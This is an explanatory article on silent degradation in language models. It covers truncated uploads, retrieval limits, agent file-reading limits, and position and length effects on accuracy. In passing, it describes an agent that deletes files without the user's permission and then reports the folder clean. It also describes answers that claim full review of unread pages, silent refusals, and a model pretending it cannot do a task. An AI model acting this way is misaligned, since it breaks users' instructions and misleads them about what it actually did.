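# Silent degradation in language models: long documents, long conversations and long reasoning that fail without a signal

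## What silent degradation is

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tend to do worse work as a document, a conversation or a chain of reasoning gets longer. This degradation is silent because the answer usually looks as finished as it would after a short task. Someone who asks about a 300-page contract gets a few tidy paragraphs, just as they would for a two-page letter. Those paragraphs may draw on only a fraction of the contract, and nothing in their wording shows this.

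### Between the file and the answer

Language models process text as tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the string "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", "is", "great" and "!". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token for English, though the ratio varies by model and language. At that ratio, a 300-page file with 500 words per page has 150,000 words, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

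The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, compares it to a "working memory" and counts the model's response toward the limit. Windows have become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of a 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The 300-page file would fit in that input more than four times, but it would fill the 200,000-token window of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and leave no room for a response. Even when a text fits, the model won't necessarily use it well. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot".

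A model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around it. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness calls the model, handles its tool calls and controls when to stop. It also supplies the model's input, so it can control how much of an attached file to include and which parts of a conversation to leave out when it exceeds the context window. Some chat products drop the oldest messages first. Others use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a shorter version, usually a summary.

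An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop so that it can read files, use tools and act over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Users also rely on both, and if an answer misses a page, they can rarely tell from its wording whether the harness or the model dropped it. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer, takes up room in the context window and is often hidden from the user.

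The answer reads equally well whether it draws on all of the input or a tenth of it, because its grammar, headings and assured tone come from the model's training. Models first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) observes that spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors of that sort disappear as models grow, while an arbitrary fact such as a pet's birthday follows no pattern. The contract supplies only the content, so a model missing nine tenths of it can still write a well-formed summary of the rest.

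The model also has no built-in way to compare what the user attached with what arrived. It computes each new token from the tokens in its window. If the harness passes on only pages 1 to 210 and adds no note about the cut, the model has a document that ends on page 210.

### The three conditions

Silent degradation is a loss of quality that grows with length, is not flagged in the output, and goes unnoticed by the reader.

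Suppose a lawyer uploads a 300-page file of supplier contracts and asks for every termination clause. The file contains 12. The answer lists 8, each with the right page, parties and notice period. Accuracy, the share of the answer that is correct, is 8 out of 8, or 100%. Completeness, the share of the required content that the answer includes, is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

The answer doesn't show that four clauses are missing. The lawyer can look up all eight clauses it lists and confirm every one. Checking them more carefully doesn't help, because a perfect answer about a file with only eight clauses would look the same. To measure completeness, someone has to know independently that the file contains twelve. Researchers often avoid this problem by planting a needle, a fact or defect of their own, in a long input and testing whether the model finds it.

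The accuracy score depends slightly on the wording. "Here are eight termination clauses" is true, but "The file contains eight termination clauses" is false, and if that sentence counts as a ninth statement, accuracy drops to 89%. With either wording, the lawyer would not know that the list is incomplete.

We can remove the conditions one at a time, starting with length. If the loss had nothing to do with length, the model would garble notice periods as often in a two-page letter as in the big file. People would soon notice the error, because they tend to try out a tool on something short, where checking everything takes a minute. These short trials don't reveal a loss that grows with length.

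Suppose instead that the answer includes the sentence "I read pages 1 to 210 and found eight clauses there." Completeness is still 67%, but the lawyer now knows that the answer is partial and where to look next. Such a sentence is a disclosure, a statement in the output of what the system did not read or do. Software can provide the information needed for a disclosure. When a recent Claude model reaches the limit of its context window partway through an answer, Anthropic's programming interface returns a stop code that identifies the cause. But the code goes to the developer's program, and the harness determines whether the user sees it.

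Or suppose the answer gives no sign of a problem, but the lawyer remembers negotiating a clause on page 260 and asks why it is missing. The lawyer has caught the mistake, but loses some time and some trust.

In a long session, a model can lose track of a side constraint as well as a fact. A side constraint is a user instruction about how a task may be done that stays in force throughout, such as asking before deleting anything. An agent may ask about the first forty files, delete the next ten without asking, and then report that the folder is clean. The report is true, so a user who looks only at the folder will find nothing wrong.

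### The rate of silent failure

The three conditions multiply:

**P(silent failure) = P(loss) × P(no disclosure given loss) × P(not noticed given both)**

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the three are independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of answers about files of a certain size lose something that matters, 90% of those answers don't disclose the loss, and readers miss the problem in 80% of the undisclosed cases. The rate of silent failure is then 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 29%, and halving any one of the factors would halve it.

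The factors have different causes and so need different remedies. Loss occurs in both the harness and the model. Whether the output discloses the loss depends on how the developer trained the model and on whether the harness records what it passed on. Whether the reader notices depends on the task, what the reader already knows, and how much time and help there is for checking. A model that makes better use of long inputs loses less, but it may be no more likely to disclose what it does lose. Adding the line "210 of 300 pages read" above the answer makes the loss visible without recovering the missing pages.

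The factors in the formula can affect one another. A reader who almost never encounters errors may stop looking for them, so a fall in the first factor can raise the third. Length can also affect all the factors at once, since checking an answer against 300 pages takes far longer than checking it against two.

"Loss" also needs a threshold, which depends on the task. Four missing clauses may not matter if the user asks what sort of contracts these are, but even one is a failure if the user asks for every clause. If a system finds each clause with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it misses at least one of 12 with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 24 clauses the figure is 71%. So the share of flawed answers rises with the size of the file even if the system handles each clause as well as before. If it also handles each clause less well in a longer file, the share rises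 faster.

### Text that never arrived and text that had no effect

Partial reading means answering about a whole input when part of it never reached the model or had no effect on the answer. Either failure could produce the lawyer's eight-clause answer, word for word. In the first case, the harness passes on only pages 1 to 210, and the four missing clauses are all in the last 90 pages. Coverage, the share of the input that demonstrably entered the model's context, is then 70%. In the second case, all 300 pages enter the context, so coverage is 100%, but four of the clauses have no effect on the answer.

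Each version needs different evidence and a different repair. A transcript, Anthropic's term for the complete record of an agent's run, including its tool calls and their results, shows which pages the model received but not which ones affected the answer. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as deleting the page with the clause and asking again to see whether the answer changes. This has to be done over several runs, since a model's output varies anyway. Missing pages can be repaired by sending them. If the model received the pages and they had no effect, the user or the harness has to change how the model works through them, perhaps by giving it thirty pages at a time.

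Text can also reach the model for one answer and be missing for a later one. In a chat that drops its oldest messages first, an attached page can be in the context window for the third question and gone by the tenth, while the user's screen still shows the attachment.

### Hallucination, refusal, ignorance and deception

Silent degradation is easy to confuse with several better-known failures. You can usually tell them apart by giving the model only the pages relevant to the question and asking again. If the answer is now right, length probably caused the error, but if it is still wrong, the cause is something else.

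**Hallucination.** OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides them into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. The list of eight clauses does neither. The clinical reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also treated omission as separate from hallucination and inaccuracy. However, *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, counts the omission of key details as a factual error when it makes the facts wrong.

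Say page 40 of a contract sets a notice period of thirty days, an amendment on page 280 changes it to ninety, and the model answers thirty. The answer matches page 40 but is wrong about the contract. It is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. If the model gets the period right when given only those two pages, it is also silent degradation. The error's origin matters more than the contradiction to anyone who wants to fix it, because a fact-checker who compares the answer with the page it cites will miss the error.

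**Refusal.** An open refusal makes it clear to the user that part of the work is undone. Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may withhold its reasons for declining but must not hide that it is declining. A refusal is harder to recognize when the model leaves out four clauses because they concern a weapons supplier, lists the other eight and doesn't mention the omission. To the lawyer, this looks the same as degradation. But length isn't the cause, so the model will probably refuse again if the lawyer submits those four pages alone. A model may also claim a limit it doesn't have. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that acknowledged it could draw a cat out of text characters but denied that it could draw a bomb. "I can't process a file this long" could be the same kind of excuse.

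**Lack of knowledge.** A model that gives a wrong birthday for an obscure person may never have had the right one, in training or in the prompt. In silent degradation over a document, the user has supplied the answer, but the failure can still look like a lack of knowledge. Suppose page 3 of a contract defines an "Exit Event" as the ending of the agreement by either party, and page 270 grants a right to an "Exit Event" without using the word "termination". If page 3 has no effect, a model looking for termination rights passes over page 270 and seems to lack the legal vocabulary. Testing it on page 270 alone is misleading, because it fails there too. Only a test with both pages shows that it could have recognized the clause.

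**Deception.** Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood. Silent degradation does not require such an attempt. The lawyer ends up believing that the list is complete, though possibly no part of the system was working towards that belief. A true answer can also mislead. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles when the developer has allowed only metric units. An answer in kilometres counts as misleading if it does not mention the conflict.

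It is hard to judge an agent's intent when its reasoning trace contains a note that the file reader stopped at page 210, but its final answer lists the eight clauses without mentioning this. The agent may have concealed the problem, or the note may have had no effect on the answer, like the amendment on page 280. The trace alone will seldom show which happened. If the answer also says "I have reviewed all 300 pages", it contains an overclaim, a statement by a model that it did work which its own record shows it did not do. A reviewer can establish the overclaim from the transcript without settling the question of intent.

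## Text that never reaches the model

When the lawyer attaches the 300-page file of contracts to a chat, the product first has to turn it into text. If the text is too long for the model, the product may cut it off, or split it into pieces and pass on only those that resemble the question. Vendors document many of these losses, but mostly in their help pages rather than in the chat.

### From file to text

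A typical PDF stores the positions of characters on a page, and software has to rebuild the sentences from them. This usually works for ordinary paragraphs. A table, however, can come out as a string of words and numbers with nothing to show which number belongs to which row. If the table listed the notice periods of six suppliers, the model would receive all six periods but would have no way to match them to the suppliers. A footnote may end up far from the sentence it qualifies. A scanned page is a picture, so it yields no text unless the software can recognize the letters.

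According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude assistant processes both the text and the visual elements of PDFs up to 100 pages long, but only the text of those with 101 to 1,000 pages. Longer PDFs produce an error message. Adding one page to a 100-page report can therefore stop Claude from processing any of its charts, and Anthropic mentions no warning when that happens. Claude can't read images embedded in other formats, such as Word files, whatever the file's length.

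Whether ChatGPT processes the images in a PDF also depends on where the user puts the file. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, updated in late November 2026, ChatGPT can analyse the charts in a PDF attached to a conversation, but may leave out the images if the user saves it as a project file. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, doesn't process images in Word files or presentations, and OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* advises users to convert these files to PDF first.

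Scans are a particular problem for the lawyer because signed amendments are often scanned. If the software extracts nothing from page 280, a page counter may still show 300 of 300 pages processed. Nous Research's *Document Extraction* documents an agent that reads only the text layer of a PDF and describes a "coverage warning" for this case.

### Cutting at a size limit

Users can't tell from an upload limit how much of a file the model will read. ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens. OpenAI doesn't say on its upload page how much of a file that long reaches the model.

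OpenAI gives more detail about ChatGPT Enterprise. According to its guide, updated in June 2026, the context window is 128,000 tokens, and uploaded documents can fill up to 110,000 of them. If a single document is longer than that, ChatGPT Enterprise puts the first 110,000 tokens in the context window and sends the rest only to a search index. The lawyer's file has about 200,000 tokens, so the model would get roughly pages 1 to 165, plus any later passages that a search finds. OpenAI warns that these details may change without notice.

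Multiple documents share the same space. ChatGPT Enterprise first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then allocates another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. Suppose the lawyer uploads a contract of 150,000 tokens and a schedule of 50,000. Each gets 27,500 tokens in the first round. In the second, the contract gets about 46,500 more and the schedule about 8,500. The model receives 49% of the contract and 72% of the schedule. The schedule would have fitted completely on its own, so adding the contract kept over a quarter of the schedule from reaching the model.

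Microsoft's Copilot has sometimes notified users of such a cut. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Don’t Feed Large Reference Documents to Copilot for Word* (2024) describes a test in which Copilot drafted text from a long reference document and displayed a caveat that the output was "based only on the first part of those files". The author knew that the second half contained useful information and could see why it was missing.

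In *Copilot in Word*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Dennis (2026) reported that Copilot failed to read all of a document of about 66,000 words and gave no warning. Dennis noticed only because the response was visibly incomplete. When asked, Copilot replied that Word had cut the text and sent it a message saying so. A model's explanation of its own software is weak evidence, but other details fit. A second user in the thread complained that Copilot could manage only the first half of a document of under 200 pages. Dennis also opened the document in a different Copilot app, which found a quotation near the end by searching for it. If Copilot's explanation was right, the harness reported the cut to the model but not to the user.

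Microsoft's *Support for summarization of very long documents* (2025) had announced summaries in Word of documents of up to about 1.5 million words, roughly 23 times the length of Dennis's. A Microsoft moderator told Dennis that the figure was a general guideline and not a guarantee. These cases involve different features. They show that a published limit for one feature is a poor guide to the limit for another, but they don't establish that Microsoft withdrew a warning it once gave. Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses*, updated in April 2026, gives no figure but warns that for some tasks Copilot will use only the beginning of a document.

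Google's Gemini app can display the message "Your uploads may be too large for the best results". Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* explains that answers may then not take all the content into account, but not which part is left out. The limit also depends on the subscription. In February 2025, 9to5Google's *Free Gemini users can now upload, analyze documents* reported a context window of 32,000 tokens, or about 50 pages, for free users and 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, for paying users. The lawyer's file would have filled a fifth of the paid window but was six times the size of the free one.

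### Chunks and retrieval

A product can search the text that doesn't fit instead of dropping it. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, splits a document into chunks and gives each one an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares the embedding of a search phrase with each chunk's embedding and passes the closest chunks to the model. ChatGPT Enterprise combines this method with keyword search, and the model writes the search phrase.

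Splitting a document into chunks can separate text that belongs together. If a chunk ends after "either party may terminate on thirty days' notice", the exception in the next sentence may not be retrieved. Similarly, a search for termination rights might find the definition of "Exit Event" but rank the clause that uses the term too low for it to be retrieved.

Even a retriever that ranks perfectly can return too little. Say the lawyer's file becomes 400 chunks of 500 tokens, and the product passes 20 of them to the model. If 30 chunks contain termination clauses, the model can see at most 20 of the 30, or two thirds. For *k* retrieved chunks and *R* relevant ones, each with its own clause to report, the upper limit is

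**completeness ≤ min(1, k / R)**

A real retriever will also return some irrelevant chunks. If only 14 of the 20 are relevant, the limit falls to 14 out of 30, or 47%.

Now suppose the lawyer asks for one supplier's notice address, which appears in a single chunk. The retriever only has to rank that chunk in the top 20, and the other 19 chunks do little harm. People who test a product with questions like this will get a good impression of it but learn almost nothing about how it handles "list every termination clause".

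More searches raise the limit, but less than proportionally when their results overlap. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT Enterprise, GPT-series models make one search per prompt, while o-series reasoning models typically make two or three and may struggle with questions that need more. OpenAI suggests asking about each US state's personnel policies separately instead of all at once. This works because the user already has a list of the states. The lawyer who asked for a list of termination clauses has no such list to work from.

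The question "Is there anything about data breaches?" is hard for another reason. A retriever may be set to return the 20 closest chunks even if none of them concerns data breaches. The model can then truthfully say that it found nothing, but it has seen only 5% of the file. Sample instructions in OpenAI's guide tell the model to reply "No information found." if the answer isn't in the document. They discourage it from making up an answer, but with a long document the reply may mean only that the search missed the passage. A request for a summary gives the retriever even less to match, since hardly any passage resembles the words "summarize this contract".

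Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, updated in March 2026, says Claude switches to retrieval when a project's files approach the limit of the context window, which lets the project hold up to ten times as much. Users see an indicator that the project is in this mode and can see Claude using the search tool. Anthropic also says the switch doesn't affect the quality of responses, but gives no measurements. OpenAI warns that its own mixture of included text and search can struggle to summarize very large documents or compare several large files. OpenAI's position is more plausible. A project ten times the size of the window can't fit in it, so compiling a complete list from the project's files would take many searches, and neither the model nor the user would have an obvious sign of when to stop.

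### What agents choose to open

An agent with access to a folder decides which files to open and how much of each to read. It often begins with a keyword search. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), He, Zhao and colleagues recorded how agents answered questions about books stored as files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searched for the names in the question and read only the passages that matched.

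The results of a keyword search depend on the words the model chooses and on the tool's settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the search skips files that a project has marked for its version-control system to ignore. Claude Code also used to report an invalid search pattern as an empty result, so an agent had no reason to suspect an error. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 returned "No files found" in this case, even when the text was there.

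Other agents read a file from the top and stop at a limit, which the vendors don't always publish. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for how much of each tool's output Codex keeps in its history, but no default. OpenAI sets it to 12,000 tokens in a sample configuration, or about 18 pages of the lawyer's file. Google's *File system tools reference* describes an optional line limit for the coding agent Gemini CLI, also without a default. Anthropic lets users override Claude Code's token limit for file reads but doesn't state the default. *claude-agent 0.2.25*, an open-source agent kit from outside Anthropic, gives figures.

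| Tool | Documented limit | What the model receives beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, text file | Token limit, default not stated | The first page and a "PARTIAL view" notice |
| Claude Code, PDF of more than 10 pages | 20 pages per read | Only the range it asked for |
| Claude Code, search by file name | 100 files | 100 files and a truncation flag |
| Claude Code, output of a successful command | About 30,000 characters | A short preview and the path to a saved file |
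| Claude Code, output of a failed command | About 10,000 characters | The beginning and end, with no saved file |
| Codex, any tool output | Adjustable, default not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI, text file | Optional line limit, default not stated | Not stated |
| claude-agent 0.2.25, text file | 2,000 lines of 2,000 characters | The first 2,000 lines, with long lines cut |

Claude Code can read at most 20 pages at a time, so it needs at least 15 reads to get through the lawyer's PDF. It also cuts off lines after 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. If each paragraph of a contract becomes one line, the end of a long clause is lost.

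Claude Code's notices give the model enough information to continue reading or to tell the user what it skipped. When Claude Code checks whether the model may edit a file, it doesn't count a partial read as having read the file. But a user who sees only the final answer has to rely on the model to pass the notice on.

Agents can also delegate reading. In Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context window and returns a single text result. The main agent doesn't see which files the subagent opened or what the tools returned. Claude Code marks the result as partial if the subagent reaches its turn limit, but not if the subagent stops early on its own and writes a confident summary.

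Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages usually adds a similar step. A small, fast model reads the page and answers a prompt about it, and Claude receives that answer instead of the page. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design". If the result suggests that something is missing from the page, the reason may be that the prompt didn't cover it.

### When selective reading does no harm

Twenty chunks of 500 tokens come to 10,000 tokens, a twentieth of the lawyer's file. Shorter inputs cost less, take less time to process and contain less irrelevant material to distract the model. Early versions of Claude Code used a retrieval index, but Anthropic's engineers dropped it and let the model search as it worked. He et al. point out that the engineers reported this from experience, without a controlled comparison.

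Their own experiment compared agents that had only the raw text with agents that also had an index describing each chapter or section. On single books, Codex with GPT-5.4 mini did equally well either way, within the margin of error, because its keyword searches were enough. When the researchers put twenty books in the folder, its score on open questions in English fell to 0.26 without the index, against 0.46 with it. Each question still concerned one book, but the agent now had to find the right one. The index helped because someone had processed every chapter beforehand, so the agent could choose what to read from a description of the whole collection. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and the leading models of late 2026 may search better.

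Selective reading is harmless if nothing in the unread text would change the answer. This is easiest to ensure when the question contains distinctive words, the answer is in one place, and no other passage can override it, as with the address for notices in a contract without amendments. The notice period on page 40 is harder to get right because the amendment on page 280 changes it. The agent has to look for amendments even though the lawyer asked only about the notice period.

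## Text that reaches the model but is poorly used

Even when the lawyer's whole file fits in the context window, the amendment on page 280 may have no effect on the answer. Since 2023, experiments have linked such failures to the passage's position in the input, the presence of similar text, and the length of the input. Researchers have measured these effects many times but are less sure of their causes.

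### How attention spreads over a long input

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then blends the information held at those tokens in proportion to their weights. If token *i* has the score *sᵢ*, then

**weight of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s₁*) + exp(*s₂*) + … + exp(*sₙ*))**

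The weights have to add up to 1, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose one token in a termination clause scores 7 and all the others score 0. That token gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.5% among 200,000, the length of the lawyer's file.

This arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't show that a trained model will miss the clause. A score of 12.3 would bring the weight back to 52%, and models run many attention calculations in parallel, so some can concentrate on the clause while others spread their weight more widely. Dilution is a plausible but unestablished reason that models miss information in long inputs.

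Position matters because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the opening of a document affects how the model processes everything after it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) finds that, as a result, the start and end of the input strongly influence the output of an untrained model, while the middle has very little influence. During the first 100 steps of training, the influence of the middle fell further relative to that of the end.

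Fully trained models also distribute attention unevenly. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews research finding that tokens at both ends of the input get disproportionate attention regardless of their meaning, and that the first few act as "attention sinks", which absorb attention even when they are unimportant. Researchers have observed these patterns directly, but the claim that they cause wrong answers is an inference, though a reasonable one.

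### Information in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the position effect widely known. Context windows were growing from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and even 100,000, and it was unclear how well models used the added space. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They also asked models to look up entries in a long list of keys and values. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. No model did equally well at every position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the document test with 20 documents, in which the answer is in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last.

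Later work found a less regular pattern. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites studies in which some models favoured the start of the input, others favoured the end, and the bias shifted with length. It also cites a study of practical retrieval systems in which position hardly mattered. Such systems retrieve misleading passages along with relevant ones, and the misleading passages do more harm in the favoured positions, which largely cancels the benefit of having relevant passages there.

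Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested newer models by placing a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition. When solved maths problems filled the rest of a 64,000-token input, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end but only 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. For three other new releases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, the difference was 4 points or less, which is within the noise for 50 problems.

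*Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls the dip a "structural inevitability" of this type of model. The three flat results suggest that training can overcome it, at least on some tasks.

But the dip came back when Zhang and colleagues removed the solutions and left only the questions. All four new models did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points. GLM-5.1 fell from 100% to 64% with just 8,000 tokens of input. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. These models had apparently often solved the wrong problem. When the researchers added a second copy of the target problem at the end of the 8,000-token input, all nine models returned to within 4 points of their usual accuracy.

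This test changes the position of the task itself rather than of a passage the task is about, so it partly measures whether a model can pick out the question it is supposed to answer. A lawyer who types a question below an attached contract has put the task at the end, so the result applies more to long prompts with instructions buried in the middle.

### Passages that resemble the right one

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which is more useful to customers if models handle long inputs badly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

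Most of the tests planted a needle in a collection of essays or scientific papers. Chroma kept the needle and the question the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text, so a drop in accuracy couldn't be due to a harder question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight versions of the needle, some closer in meaning to the question than others. In short inputs, models did well even with the looser matches. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the loose matches than for the close ones. The clause in the lawyer's file that grants a right to an "Exit Event" without mentioning termination is a loose match.

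Chroma then added distractors, passages on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew as the input got longer. A file of supplier contracts naturally contains many distractors, because every contract has a notice period but only one answers a question about a particular supplier.

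When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. In another test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either the full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better on the short prompts. Given one full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat did not include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting.

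Two of Chroma's results don't fit the usual explanations. Chroma placed the needle at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that position mattered. Models also did consistently better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences, though one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma says it can't explain the mechanism behind any of its findings.

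Its simplest test asked models to copy lists of 25 to 10,000 words that were identical except for one, such as "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Accuracy fell with length in every model. Some models stopped early, and others repeated the word until they reached their output limit. In a 5,000-word list, Qwen3-8B began writing about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Models were also more likely to misplace the odd word when it came later in the list, an error few readers would spot. The output in this test is as long as the input, so the test measures long writing as much as long reading.

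*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested more recent models with stronger distractors. The model had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random strings (128,000 tokens). The researchers then added eight decoys, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. They ran a similar test on the words of real documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the models' high reasoning setting.

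| Model | Random strings, no decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys next to the target | Real documents, no decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys next to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 1 | 98 | 61 | 49 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0 | 70 | 36 | 36 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 2 | 64 | 6 | 11 | 56 |

The decoys were harmful only when spread through the input. Jain and Velingker speculate that a cluster of near-sorted words stands out as a region to examine closely. Scattered decoys did much less damage in real documents than in random strings, so the near-zero scores are a poor guide to how these models would handle a contract.

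Many of the failures weren't silent, either. The main cause of failure was running out of tokens, since the researchers capped each output, including the reasoning, at 16,000. With a cap of 128,000, GPT-5.4 solved 92% of the random-string tasks without decoys, up from 62%.

The wording of the request also affected performance. In an easier search task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59% when the prompt asked for all matching sequences instead of any one, even though each list still contained only one. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 2 points. Similarly, a model asked to "list every termination clause" must check the whole file, while a model asked to "find a termination clause" can stop at the first.

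### Length without distraction

In most of these tests, a longer input also contains more material to confuse the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of confusing material. They took short problems in arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge and programming, and put the evidence for each at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

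The main results come from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With 30,000 tokens of filler, accuracy fell by 12 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model and task. The largest drop was Llama's, from 96% to 11%, on a task that involved adding three numbers from a list. But the share of those problems that Llama recited correctly also fell by 17 points, so part of the drop may come from failing to find the numbers. The general-knowledge questions give a cleaner comparison, because Llama recited 97% of them exactly with or without the filler. Its accuracy on them still fell from 63% to 39%, where guessing would score 25%.

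Du and colleagues then removed the distraction in stages. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, Llama still lost 20 points on the general-knowledge questions. When they masked the filler so that it received no attention weight, Llama lost 21. Dilution can't explain that loss, because the model spread its attention over the same tokens as in the short version. Only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. In another version, they put the evidence next to the question and 30,000 blank spaces in front of both, and Llama lost 19 points.

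Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, which goes slightly too far because no single version of the experiment removed both the extra text and the distance. Still, the experiments show that a small model can lose accuracy even when the text contains nothing misleading and the model finds the evidence. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models with a positional bias, which fits the results, but they didn't test this explanation.

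Larger commercial models of the time mostly held up better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved at school maths. A Claude model lost 68 points on the general-knowledge questions but only 6 on school maths. The paper does not explain this odd result.

The model recovered much of the loss when asked to copy out the relevant text first and then solve the problem from that copy in a fresh prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this method raised Mistral's score in school maths from 36% to 67%. It works only if the model copies the right text.

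A model may quote the lawyer's notice clause perfectly and still work out the wrong deadline from it, so checking the quotation won't reveal the error.

Some explanations of the length effect are little more than conjecture. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report that one model's reading comprehension score fell sharply, from about 0.56 to 0.30, at 40% to 50% of the context window. The model was Qwen2.5-7B. However, they used different texts and questions at each length, and took the shortest and the longer texts from separate datasets, so the longer texts may have had harder questions.

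They attribute the cliff partly to the model's position encoding, whose pattern they say repeats after about 63,000 tokens, or 48% of the window. Their own formula puts the cliff at 40% to 50% of that distance, which is only 19% to 24% of the window. They also blame scattered attention and an information bottleneck, but they describe both as a "conceptual framework" and report no measurements of either in the model.

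### Questions over large collections

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured the loss on a task closer to the lawyer's. Roig used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Software generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so it could also score the answers automatically. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

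Roig tested 26 of the models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, choosing the best randomness setting for each. The median drop in accuracy was 10.4 points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. One very small model improved, but from a score of 25%. The fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models, including GLM 4.5 Air, where it went from 3% to 12%.

Good results at one length didn't guarantee good results at the next. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens and 86% at 128,000, but only 38% at 200,000, where it also fabricated answers to 72% of the questions about things that didn't exist. A company that had tested it at 128,000 tokens would have had little warning of this drop. The lawyer might get a notice address for a supplier that isn't in the file, in the same format as the real addresses.

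Accuracy fell most on questions that combined several documents. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly, but its score for counts, totals and comparisons across documents had fallen from 93% to 61%. Length was not the only cause, because a longer input also contained more documents, and a question about all of them required more work.

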